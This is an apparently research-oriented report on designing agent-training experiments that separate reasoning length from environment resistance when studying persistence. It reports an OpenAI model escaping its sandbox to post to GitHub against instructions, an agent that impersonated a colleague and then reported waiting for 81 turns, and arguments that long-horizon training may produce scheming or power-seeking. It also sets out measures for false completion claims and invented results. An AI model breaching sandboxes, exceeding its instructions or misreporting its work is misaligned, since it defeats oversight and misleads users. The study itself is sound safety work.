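# Experimental designs that separate token count from environment resistance in agent training

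## What are the two kinds of length in agent training, and why separate them?

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. The model writes text, the software runs any commands in it, and the results come back as more text. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

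People often call agent training "long-horizon", which can mean that the model writes a lot of reasoning before it finishes, or that it acts many times in an environment that may fail, vary at random or make a mistake permanent. A training run can easily increase both kinds of length at once. If the agent then becomes unusually willing to push on past obstacles, nobody can tell which kind was responsible.

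### How an agent is trained

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens a model writes while working towards an answer form its chain of thought. A tool call is a short structured message that names a tool and the inputs to pass to it. One turn is one cycle in which the agent acts and the environment answers. (Turns and tool calls need not match: in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent may call several tools in one turn, or none.)

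The environment usually doesn't receive the agent's chain of thought. In *SAPO* (2026), which presents a training algorithm for agents, each response contains a reasoning segment and a command, and only the command goes to the environment. So an agent can reason for 50 tokens or 5,000 before issuing the same command without changing how the environment responds.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, beginning with the instruction. In *RC-GRPO* (2026), an episode ends when the agent issues a "done" command or reaches the step cap, which is the maximum number of turns. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final result, such as 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it does not.

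*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a notation that helps separate the kinds of length. At turn $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which is the task and everything it has done and seen so far. It draws an action $a_t$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$ drawn from $P(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$. After at most $T$ turns, a program checks the result and gives a reward $R$. Reasoning length is a property of $a_t$, if one counts the reasoning as part of the action, as *ECHO* (2026) does. $T$ limits the number of turns, a tool's unreliability is a property of $P$, and $R$ determines what training rewards. In principle, an experimenter can change any one of these without changing the others.

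A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and judges each attempt against the rest of its group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

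A positive advantage makes an attempt's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two out of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

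In the standard version, every token the model generated in an attempt receives the same advantage. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as treating the entire run as one action. This complicates the study of persistence, because a successful attempt that included three pointless retries also reinforces those retries.

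### What "long horizon" can measure

"Length" can refer to at least five quantities: the tokens a model generates, the turns it takes, the length of the context it has to read, the time on the clock, and the number of changes it makes to the world. These can differ greatly within a single run, so an agent that looks persistent by its turn count may have done very little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions and took 22 minutes, but the agent changed the outside world only twice, and those two changes, the renamed account and the misdirected message, did the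 damage.

Context length needs separate treatment from horizon because it describes the model rather than the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it requires, whereas context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. The software around the model can summarise or discard old material between turns, so a task with a long horizon may fit into a short context.

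The horizon a task requires can also differ from the horizon of a particular run. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If each operation fails with probability $q$, and the agent repeats it until it works, a task of $n$ operations takes $n/(1-q)$ attempts on average. With $n = 20$ and $q = 0.75$, the average is eighty attempts, although the required horizon is still twenty.

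An experimenter can choose the required horizon, the step cap and the failure rate, but the realised horizon depends partly on the agent's behaviour, because an agent that gives up early has short runs. Sorting agents by run length and then reporting that those with long runs persist more would therefore be circular.

The step cap can also remove the learning signal. With a cap of forty turns on the task above, the agent completes about ten of its twenty operations on average and almost never finishes. Under an outcome reward, nearly every attempt then scores zero, so GRPO usually has no differences in reward to learn from. A researcher might conclude that the unreliable environment failed to teach persistence, when the cap was the cause.

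### Twelve thousand tokens, two ways

Two agents can generate the same number of tokens per episode but act on the environment a different number of times. For example, an agent that takes three turns of 4,000 tokens and one that takes forty turns of 300 tokens both generate 12,000 tokens, but the first acts on the environment three times and the second forty times. We can compare them further by assuming that the environment returns 500 tokens after each action and that each action is one tool call with an independent 10% chance of failing.

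| Per episode | Three long turns | Forty short turns |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Generated tokens per turn | 4,000 | 300 |
| Tokens returned by the environment | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Generated and returned tokens together | 13,500 | 32,000 |
| Expected tool failures | 0.3 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 27% | 98.5% |

So the two setups can use the same total number of tokens and still differ in how much the agent reasons per turn. Fixing the tokens per episode lets the tokens per turn vary by a factor of thirteen, while the total grows with the number of turns if the tokens per turn are fixed instead. The forty-turn agent also reads far more text, unless the software trims its history. Although the tools are equally reliable in both setups, the forty-turn agent almost always has to deal with a tool failure, and the three-turn agent usually does not.

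An agent can take forty turns in an environment where nothing goes wrong, but if it makes one call per turn, it needs at least four turns to meet four failed calls. The cleanest comparison therefore holds the number of turns high and varies how often the environment fails.

Training algorithms can also treat length differently, so two laboratories could train on identical episodes and still reinforce long runs to very different degrees. The GRPO formula in *ATOD* (2026) averages over the tokens of each run, so two runs of 12,000 tokens carry the same weight however many turns they contain. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a variant that counts each run's reward once per turn when computing the mean and standard deviation. If a group contains a three-turn run that succeeds and a forty-turn run that fails, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, while the variant gives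 about +3.65 and −0.27. If the forty-turn run succeeds and the three-turn run fails, the variant gives the long run only about +0.27 and the short run about −3.65.

### Environment resistance

This report uses "environment resistance" as a working label, not an established term, for whatever stops a sensible action from having its intended effect or stops the agent from repairing the result. It includes random outcomes, as when the same move sometimes lands the agent in the wrong place. It also includes tool failures, whether transient, such as a timeout that may go away if the agent repeats the call, or permanent, such as a service that has shut down. Irreversible steps also count, since an agent that has sent a payment may have no practical way to return to the earlier state.

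The word "sensible" excludes the agent's own mistakes from the definition. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner met very little resistance in this sense, because the chat system did what the agent told it to.

Different kinds of resistance reward different behavior, so resistance should not be treated as a single scale. Retrying helps when failures are transient but wastes turns when they are permanent, and irreversible steps reward care before acting. An agent could learn opposite habits from these conditions, so if an experiment mixes all three and finds no average effect, the separate effects may have cancelled out.

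### Four explanations of persistence

Persistence here means continued action towards the task after an obstacle, relative to the number of obstacles met. Why might training increase it?

Long reasoning is one possible explanation for why agents become stubborn. An agent that writes long chains of thought practices noticing that an approach has failed and trying another within its own text, and the habit might carry over to failures that come from a tool. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from a few hundred tokens to ten thousand during training while the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose. If this explanation is right, long training on mathematics problems could make agents stubborn without any tool use.

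Alternatively, the number of turns alone might teach an agent to keep going, even in an environment that offers no resistance. GRPO reinforces every decision in a successful episode, which means thirty-nine decisions to continue and one to stop in a forty-turn episode, but only two decisions to continue in a three-turn episode.

On the resistance view, the agent has to meet obstacles in order to learn how to handle them. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* offers a principle that would support this: training shapes what the agent itself caused in the rewarded attempts. The essay cites an experiment by Held and Hein in which one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode through the same visual scene in a gondola, and only the walking kitten developed normal coordination. By the same reasoning, an agent that has never seen a failed tool call has never produced a response to one,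 and training has had no such response to strengthen. (The essay uses the principle to argue about taste in research and writing, so the application to tool failures is an extrapolation.)

Alternatively, obstacles may have no particular effect, and the agent may learn whichever response earned reward, whether that was continuing after a failure or dropping a blocked route early. To distinguish this from the resistance view, an experimenter would keep the failures the same and change only whether continuing earns reward.

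These explanations can all be partly true, and they can depend on one another. For example, long reasoning might help only agents that have something to reason about, such as an error message.

Some evidence suggests that multi-turn reinforcement learning largely improves recovery from errors rather than decision-making in general. Zhu and colleagues compared a model before and after this training in identical situations. Over all the situations sampled, the trained version made the better next move in only 46.8% of cases on a programming benchmark and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a grid game. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, the trained version completed the task more often than the untrained one, by 51.3% to 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% on the programming benchmark. This is roughly what one would expect if experience of things going wrong matters, but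 the comparison cannot establish that, because the untrained version lacked the turns, the obstacles and the reward alike. The obstacle in the test was also a bad move in the agent's own history rather than a tool that doesn't work.

### Why the answer matters

Persistence is useful unless the agent ought to respect the obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work autonomously for very long periods, that often kept trying where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case, its instructions were to post results only on Slack, but it followed a benchmark's instructions to make a submission on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block such access, and made the submission. Earlier models gave up on that step. OpenAI paused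 access to the model and restored it after adding new evaluations, further training and monitoring.

OpenAI did not isolate which part of the training produced this persistence, and the remedy depends on the cause. If agents push past barriers because doing so earned reward, developers can stop rewarding it. If the habit comes from the length of the reasoning or the episodes, changing how blocked actions are scored may do little, and developers would face a harder choice between agents that keep working on long tasks and agents that stop at barriers.

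The other reason concerns the goals agents might develop. *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026), also on LessWrong, argues that long-horizon reinforcement learning will turn AI systems into consequentialists, which choose actions for their effects on some final outcome and therefore tend to find power useful. It separates three influences: the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they demand, possibly with feedback from the real world. The post reports no experiment, but it treats task length and contact with the world as separate.

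The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more cautious version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He considers an AI that games its training to gain power later, which would require a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Suppose developers train a model on month-long episodes. Training penalizes the model for ignoring consequences within the month, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about anything later, because later events can't affect the updates. This is true whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and a long-term goal could build on those habits.

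Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, starts from similar premises but places the emphasis the opposite way. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Shah said that developers might run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", and that by default we should expect a system that seeks reward within that period, not one with ambitious goals that need much longer. Shah does not rule out that deception learned on short tasks could generalise to long ones. The two sides disagree largely about how far habits spread beyond the conditions that produced them, and neither has much data.

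Carlsmith's "episode", the span of time over which training actually pushes the model to care about consequences, can also differ from the unit that developers choose to call an episode. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, another part of the same report, draws this distinction and describes a game in which an agent can each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Training that treats each day as a separate episode ought to teach the agent to take the point, but Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that agents trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes learned to give.

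Neither token count nor turn count measures that span. A model can write 12,000 tokens of reasoning in minutes, and forty turns may take less time than a single slow tool call. An experiment on tokens, turns and resistance can still investigate the indirect part of Carlsmith's argument, which concerns habits of looking ahead. If those habits come from long chains of thought, they could appear in models that have only solved mathematics problems and have never had a long episode in Carlsmith's sense.

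## How can reasoning length be held fixed?

The tokens an agent generates in an episode equal the number of turns it takes times the average number of tokens it writes per turn. If the agent takes $K$ turns and writes $\ell_t$ tokens in turn $t$, the total is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \ell_t = K\bar{\ell}$$

By the end, the agent's context also contains everything the environment returned. Leaving aside the instruction, and assuming that the software discards nothing, the context has length

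$$C = L + \sum_{t=1}^{K} |o_{t+1}|$$

where $|o_{t+1}|$ is the number of tokens the environment returns after turn $t$.

This accounting limits what an experiment can keep constant. Suppose the three-turn and forty-turn agents from the earlier example become two training arms, meaning two versions of the training setup. If both generate 12,000 tokens in total, the three-turn agent generates 4,000 per turn and the forty-turn agent generates 300. If both instead generate 4,000 per turn, the forty-turn total rises to 160,000. A comparison of acting with thinking therefore has to let either the total or the tokens per turn vary. Even with equal totals of 12,000, if the environment returns 200 tokens per turn, the contexts end at different lengths, 12,600 and 20,000 tokens. Padding each of the three-turn agent's observations to about 2,667 tokens would equalise the contexts, but that agent would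 then have about thirteen times as much text to read after each action as the forty-turn agent.

Varying resistance instead of turns avoids this in principle, because both arms can then have the same number of turns. In practice, obstacles add turns. If half the calls fail, a task of twenty operations takes forty turns on average. Giving the reliable arm forty operations would equalise the turns but make its task longer. A better control might be to give the reliable arm twenty operations that each need a routine second call, such as a confirmation, so that both arms take about forty turns but only one meets failures.

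### Length as a mediator

Obstacles may also make an agent write more, since an error message gives it something to reason about. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports figures for a three-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with the help of Python code. The model generated a median of 107 tokens in later turns when its first tool call worked, and 2,048 when it failed. These figures don't show how much of the extra text the failures caused, because a hard problem can lead to both broken code and long reasoning. Many of the failures were also probably the model's own coding errors, which are not resistance in the sense used here.

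If the effect is real, reasoning length is a mediator, meaning that the treatment changes it and it in turn changes the outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. Comparing treated with untreated patients, while letting them all take aspirin as they normally would, measures the drug's total effect. To measure the drug's effect at a particular dose of aspirin, called a controlled direct effect, the researcher has to fix everyone's aspirin at that dose.

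For agents, let $a$ stand for training with resistance, $a'$ for training without it, $m$ for a chosen reasoning length and $Y$ for persistence. The total effect is

$$E[Y(a)] - E[Y(a')]$$

and the controlled direct effect at length $m$ is

$$E[Y(a,m)] - E[Y(a',m)]$$

A developer deciding whether to include unreliable tools in training probably wants the total effect, because the developer won't limit how long the agent reasons. A researcher who wants to know whether obstacles affect the agent other than by lengthening its reasoning wants the controlled direct effect. Even if an experiment that fixes length finds no effect, resistance could still make agents much more persistent, solely by making them reason longer.

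The controlled direct effect can also depend on the length chosen. Suppose resistance raises the rate at which an agent continues after obstacles from 50% to 55% at 300 tokens per turn, but from 50% to 75% at 3,000. The effect is then 5 percentage points at one length and 25 at the other, and a study that fixed a single length would find only one of them. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that, in such a case, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not meaningfully measure the part of the effect that runs through the mediator.

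Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at the level the same individual would have had without the treatment. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* treats controlled direct effects as testable by experiment and natural effects as untestable, since nobody can observe one patient both treated and untreated. This obstacle looks smaller for language models, because an experimenter can train one copy of a model without resistance, record how much it writes, and impose those lengths on a second copy trained with resistance. Random sampling would still make the runs differ, so this would only approximate the natural effect.

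An experimenter also has to decide when to fix length, because it affects both what the agent learns in training and how it behaves at test time. If the arms differ in length at both stages, either difference could explain a gap in persistence. Testing every trained agent at the same set of lengths would separate the two effects.

### What each control distorts

A hard cap stops the model after a set number of tokens, but it does not lengthen short episodes. If the cap cuts off a turn before the agent has written its command, the environment receives nothing and the agent may lose the episode. Training under a cap therefore rewards brevity, most strongly in whichever arm makes the agent write more. Caps can also distort measurements. The median of 2,048 tokens after a failed call equals the limit per turn in the main experiments of *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, so it may partly reflect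 a cap.

Budget forcing can both shorten and lengthen a model's reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for a model that solves problems in a single response. If the model reaches the upper limit, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software suppresses that marker and appends "Wait". This kept the model within its limit in every evaluation run, compared with 40% of runs when the researchers only stated a token limit in the prompt. They also tried asking for a number of reasoning steps, each of about 100 tokens, but the model wrote longer steps when asked for fewer, so the total hardly changed. An agent with a limit on turns could similarly offset it by writing more in each turn.

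But budget forcing changes more than length. Muennighoff and colleagues used it to raise their model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 50% to 57%, but the gains flattened out by the sixth time they suppressed the end marker, and suppressing it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended reasoning further on school mathematics. One model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Its answers to the same question also varied more as the forced reasoning grew. So an arm with forced long reasoning may behave erratically in ways that one with naturally long reasoning would not.

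Inserting "Wait" causes a more specific problem for research on persistence, because it pushes the model to continue when it was about to stop, and stopping is one of the things the experiment needs to measure. An experimenter could reduce this problem by inserting "Wait" only in the reasoning within a turn and always letting the agent end the episode. The experimenter should also exclude the inserted words from the training loss, or the agent may learn to write them itself.

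One can also put a length target in the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem and trained with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|m - L|$$

where $m$ is the target, $L$ is the length of the response and $\alpha = 0.0003$. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore costs 0.3, when a correct answer is worth 1. The trained model's average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but was 20–40% off on tests from other fields. An environment full of error messages might count as another field, in which case the control would be weakest exactly where the experiment needs it.

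In an agent experiment, the target would also change what training teaches about retrying. If the target covers the whole episode, a retry that adds 300 tokens beyond the limit lowers the reward by 0.09, and ten such retries lower it by 0.9, nearly the reward for finishing the task. The agent might learn to give up to stay within the limit. A target per turn avoids this, but with GRPO, including length in the reward creates a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. Two failed attempts that miss their targets by 0 and 100 tokens earn 0 and −0.03, and standardising these rewards gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if one attempt had succeeded. An arm with more failures would therefore devote more of its training to hitting length targets.

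The crudest method is to pad the shorter arm with irrelevant filler text. This equalises context size but not reasoning, so it can test whether an agent behaves differently merely because its history is long. The filler itself may affect the results, because the model performs a further round of computation for every token and small additions can change its answers. When Muennighoff and colleagues twice stopped a model from ending its reasoning, its accuracy on 198 science questions was 55.1% with no word added and 59.6% with each of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The difference is nine answers, which could be partly chance.

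### Matching episodes afterwards

Letting every agent write as much as it likes and then comparing only episodes of equal length can create a difference where none exists. In the invented example below, training with resistance adds 4,000 tokens to every episode and has no effect on persistence. On hard tasks, agents write more and are less likely to continue after an obstacle.

| Training arm | Task | Episodes | Tokens per episode | Episodes in which the agent continued |
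|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without resistance | Easy | 100 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Without resistance | Hard | 100 | 8,000 | 40 |
| With resistance | Easy | 100 | 8,000 | 80 |
| With resistance | Hard | 100 | 12,000 | 40 |

In each arm, agents continued in 120 of 200 episodes (60%). But keeping only the 8,000-token episodes means comparing hard tasks in one arm with easy tasks in the other. The continuation rates are then 40% and 80%, so resistance appears to double persistence.

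This is a form of collider bias, and randomising the arms does not prevent it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes an experiment on whether religious services affect self-rated health, in which researchers adjust for participants' religiosity after the services. If childhood deprivation affects both religiosity and health, this adjustment introduces a bias that the randomised experiment did not have. The remedy in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* is to measure such variables before assigning the treatment. For agents, that means recording each task's difficulty in advance and comparing the arms on the same tasks. In the table, this comparison correctly shows no difference.

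Selecting responses by length can mislead about how length affects accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses until one came in below a token limit. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits, even though forcing the same model to think longer had improved it. They suspect that short responses tend to come from a model that was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Selecting agents' episodes by length would probably also sort them by how much they backtrack, which is close to the behaviour under study.

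### How the loss treats long episodes

Even when two arms differ in nothing but length, the training algorithm may not treat them alike. Because standard GRPO averages the loss within each attempt before averaging over the group, a token in attempt $i$ has weight

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the attempt's length. If an agent writes a 100-token retry in a failed attempt of 3,000 tokens, the retry carries one-thirtieth of the attempt's weight. In a failed attempt of 12,000 tokens it carries only 1/120. So with equal advantages, training discourages the same retry four times as strongly in the shorter attempt.

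Dividing the loss by response length can also change length itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this division favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among incorrect ones. The paper's remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In an experiment on mathematics problems, responses under ordinary GRPO kept growing after improvement in the reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. An experimenter who sees an agent's reasoning lengthen under resistance should check whether the loss caused this, because resistance causes more failures and ordinary GRPO penalises long failures less per token.

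It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias is modest there and more serious in a related algorithm, GSPO. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses became much longer than correct ones when a small model was trained with GRPO.

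The main alternative, which DAPO uses, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token then has the same weight before the advantage is applied, so long attempts have the most influence. A third option is to give every turn equal weight. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which one attempt succeeded after 14 turns and 1,663 tokens and another failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. The rules divide the influence between these two attempts as follows.

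| What gets equal weight | Share of the successful attempt | Share of the failed attempt | Average weight of a token in the success relative to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 50% | 50% | 3.9 |
| Each token | 20.5% | 79.5% | 1.0 |
| Each turn | 21.9% | 78.1% | 1.1 |

The choice of rule can reverse what an agent learns about tools. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares the first two rules on the same 500 batches of training data by adding up the positive and negative weights on tool-call tokens. In 73.6% of batches, the sum was positive with equal weight per attempt, which on balance encourages the tool calls, and negative with equal weight per token, which discourages them.

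Zhang and colleagues also varied whether a group's average reward in training counted each attempt once or once per turn, and whether the loss gave equal weight to attempts or tokens. After 150 updates on ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate ranged from 38.3% to 82.8% across the four combinations. These were single runs, and results on an online shopping task were mixed, so the size of the gap may not be typical. Still, if these choices can affect success that much, they could plausibly affect persistence too.

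No rule for normalising the loss is neutral between arms of different lengths. If every attempt in one arm is four times as long as in another, each token in the longer arm gets a quarter of the weight, whether the loss is averaged over attempts or over all tokens. Dividing by a constant keeps the weight per token the same but gives the longer arm four times as much total weight, though optimisers that rescale their updates may undo part of this. When all attempts have the same length, averaging over attempts and averaging over tokens are equivalent, which is a good reason to fix total length during training even if it isn't the length of most interest. Where lengths differ, running the experiment under two rules would show whether the result depends on the choice.

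### Do equal counts mean equal reasoning?

Even if both arms generate exactly 300 tokens per turn, one might still do far more reasoning than the other. GRPO reinforces useless reasoning in a successful attempt just as it reinforces pointless retries. Unless the reward penalises length, there is no particular pressure to remove this reasoning, so a model may keep writing passages that merely accompanied success early in training. It may even learn to choose the right action without its written reasoning but still produce it.

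*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* finds that self-reflection is more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs than in its base model's, but is not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version of their model with the target length as a maximum, and it often outperformed the exact-length version while using as few as half the tokens.

Resistance could add useless tokens. When a tool fails at random, an agent may write a long analysis of the error, repeat the call and succeed. The agent succeeded only because it repeated the call, but training reinforces the analysis too. If the arms were matched on token count, the arm with resistance would then contain less useful reasoning, which is what the experiment should have held fixed. A length penalty might remove some of the excess, but it could also teach the model to compress its reasoning into words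 that people find harder to follow.

The best reply is to fix length at several values. For example, experimenters could train agents at 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens per turn, each with and without resistance, in a full factorial design that also varies the other factors. This suits the controlled direct effect, which Pearl shows researchers can estimate when they randomise both the treatment and the mediator. Aggarwal and Welleck drew a random target between 100 and 4,000 tokens for each problem, so their method could even randomise length within a single arm. The analysis should then compare agents by the target they received rather than the length they produced, because sorting by produced length would bring back the bias from matching.

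If persistence barely changes across this tenfold range within each arm, a difference in useful tokens can hardly explain a gap between the arms. If persistence rises steeply with length, the objection is stronger. An agent trained with resistance at 1,000 tokens per turn might persist as much as one trained without it at 3,000, either because resistance has its own effect or because it makes each token of reasoning more useful. Researchers can investigate this by deleting the trained agents' reasoning at test time and making them act at once. If their responses to obstacles stay the same, the written reasoning was probably not producing them. If the responses change, the cause is less certain, since an agent that has always reasoned before acting may do badly without reasoning simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

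## How are retries, workarounds and giving up measured?

If an agent queries a database for last month's sales and the call times out, it might retry the query, look for the figures in a spreadsheet, tell the user that the database is down, or make up a number. A single persistence score would combine these responses, although some are useful and others harmful.

The table defines seven measures that a program could code from a log of the agent's calls, the tools' answers and the final message.

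| Measure | What to look for in the log | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate retry | The next call uses the same tool with the same aim | Failed calls after which the agent could still act |
| Later retry | The agent repeats the failed call after doing something else | Failed calls without an immediate retry, where the agent could still act |
| Workaround | The agent pursues the same aim by another route | Failed calls after which another route existed |
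| Giving up | The agent ends the episode with the task undone and budget left | Failed calls after which the agent could still act |
| False claim of completion | The final message claims success, but a checker finds the task undone | Episodes that the agent ended with the task undone |
| Invented result | The final answer states a value that is wrong or that no tool output supports | Episodes in which a failure withheld or corrupted information |
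| Continuing on an impossible task | The agent makes another attempt at something it cannot do | Failed calls on unsolvable tasks |

The log also has to record whether the test software caused each failure, because an agent that corrects its own misspelled file name has not overcome any resistance. "The same aim" is the hardest part to code, but experimenters can make it easier by building each task with a known set of routes to the answer. None of these measures shows whether an agent is pursuing a goal or repeating a habit. Experimenters need tests that change the goal to find that out.

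### Rates per opportunity

The number of retries depends partly on how many failures agents meet. If agents in one training arm meet 100 failures and retry 60 of them, and agents in another meet 20 and retry 15, the first arm has four times as many retries but a lower retry rate (60% against 75%). Counts of a web agent's back-button presses have the same weakness, since an agent that takes more wrong turns has more reasons to go back.

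Pooling the failures from all episodes can also mislead. Suppose every task contains ten obstacles in a row, and an agent continues past all ten in half of its runs but stops at the first in the other half. One run of each kind adds up to eleven obstacles met and ten passed, so the pooled rate is 91%, although the agent gave up at the first obstacle half the time. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the rate for the first obstacle in each episode separately. If the software places that obstacle at random, agents in both arms also meet it under similar conditions, whereas only the agents that kept going meet the later ones.

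### Retries when tools fail at random

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measured retries in a simulated computer system whose 28 tools had meaningless names, so agents had to discover what each tool did by trying it. Each episode contained five tasks, each with a budget of 100 steps. In one condition, every valid call had a 15% chance of returning a timeout instead of its result. The researchers recorded how often agents repeated a timed-out call immediately and how often they did so eventually.

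| Model | Repeated at once | Repeated eventually | Episodes completed | Failures in which the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.8% | 78.7% | 100% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 58.6% | 5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.9% | 59.4% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 18.7% | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0% | 100% |

The last column averages all the conditions with scrambled names, and the others describe the condition with random timeouts. GPT-5.4 retried far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it had quit every time it failed, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never quit. An agent can therefore be quick both to retry a call and to abandon the task. If a single score combined the two habits, the ranking of these models would depend on how much weight each habit received.

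A low retry rate isn't necessarily a fault here, because an agent exploring unfamiliar tools may get a timeout from one it didn't need. Failed calls also did not use up the budget, which is unusual, and agents might retry less if each attempt used a turn.

In another condition, the software reassigned a quarter of the tool names between tasks. Toh and colleagues measured over-persistence by counting calls to names that no longer did what the agent had learned. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task and GPT-5.4 made 0.83, but GPT-5.4 had fewer chances to make them because it quit so readily. Dividing the calls by the number of chances to use an outdated name would give a fairer comparison.

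In the same condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 10% of episodes with low reasoning effort at test time and quit the rest. With high effort, it completed 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 also did better with more effort, but it never quit, even at low effort, where all its failures came from running out of steps. More reasoning may therefore make Gemini less likely to quit but only help Claude waste fewer steps in its search.

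### The hazard of quitting

To describe when agents give up, researchers can use survival analysis, which medicine uses to study the time until an event such as death. The hazard of quitting at turn $t$ is the chance that an agent quits then, given that its episode is still running:

$$h(t) = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent quits at turn } t}{\text{runs still going at the start of turn } t}$$

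If quitting is the only way a run can end before the cap, the share of runs that last beyond turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(j)\bigr)$$

A constant hazard of 2% sounds small, but over forty turns it would end 55% of runs.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the episode or keep waiting, and it received two if it waited to the end. About one agent in six took the marshmallow early, and 6.2% did so at the first step. The researchers then fitted the model

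$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \mathbf{X}_i^{T}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\alpha_t$ lets the baseline hazard change from step to step and $\mathbf{X}_i$ describes the experimental condition of run $i$. Requiring agents to question themselves before each choice raised the odds of quitting by about 10% per step, so extra deliberation slightly reduced persistence. Nothing in the task failed, though, so the result may not carry over to obstacles. An experiment on resistance could use the same model with the training arm and the number of failures so far as predictors.

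Survival analysis treats a run that reaches the step cap as censored, because it shows only that the agent lasted at least that long. The run counts among those still going at every turn up to the cap and then drops out of the calculation. Counting it as giving up would make an agent look less persistent just because obstacles had slowed it down. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 merged running out of budget with failure.

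An agent that finishes the task can no longer give up, so completion competes with quitting. If $g_t$ is the hazard of giving up and $s_t$ the hazard of finishing, the share of runs that end in giving up by turn $K$ is

$$F_G(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} g_t \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} (1 - g_j - s_j)$$

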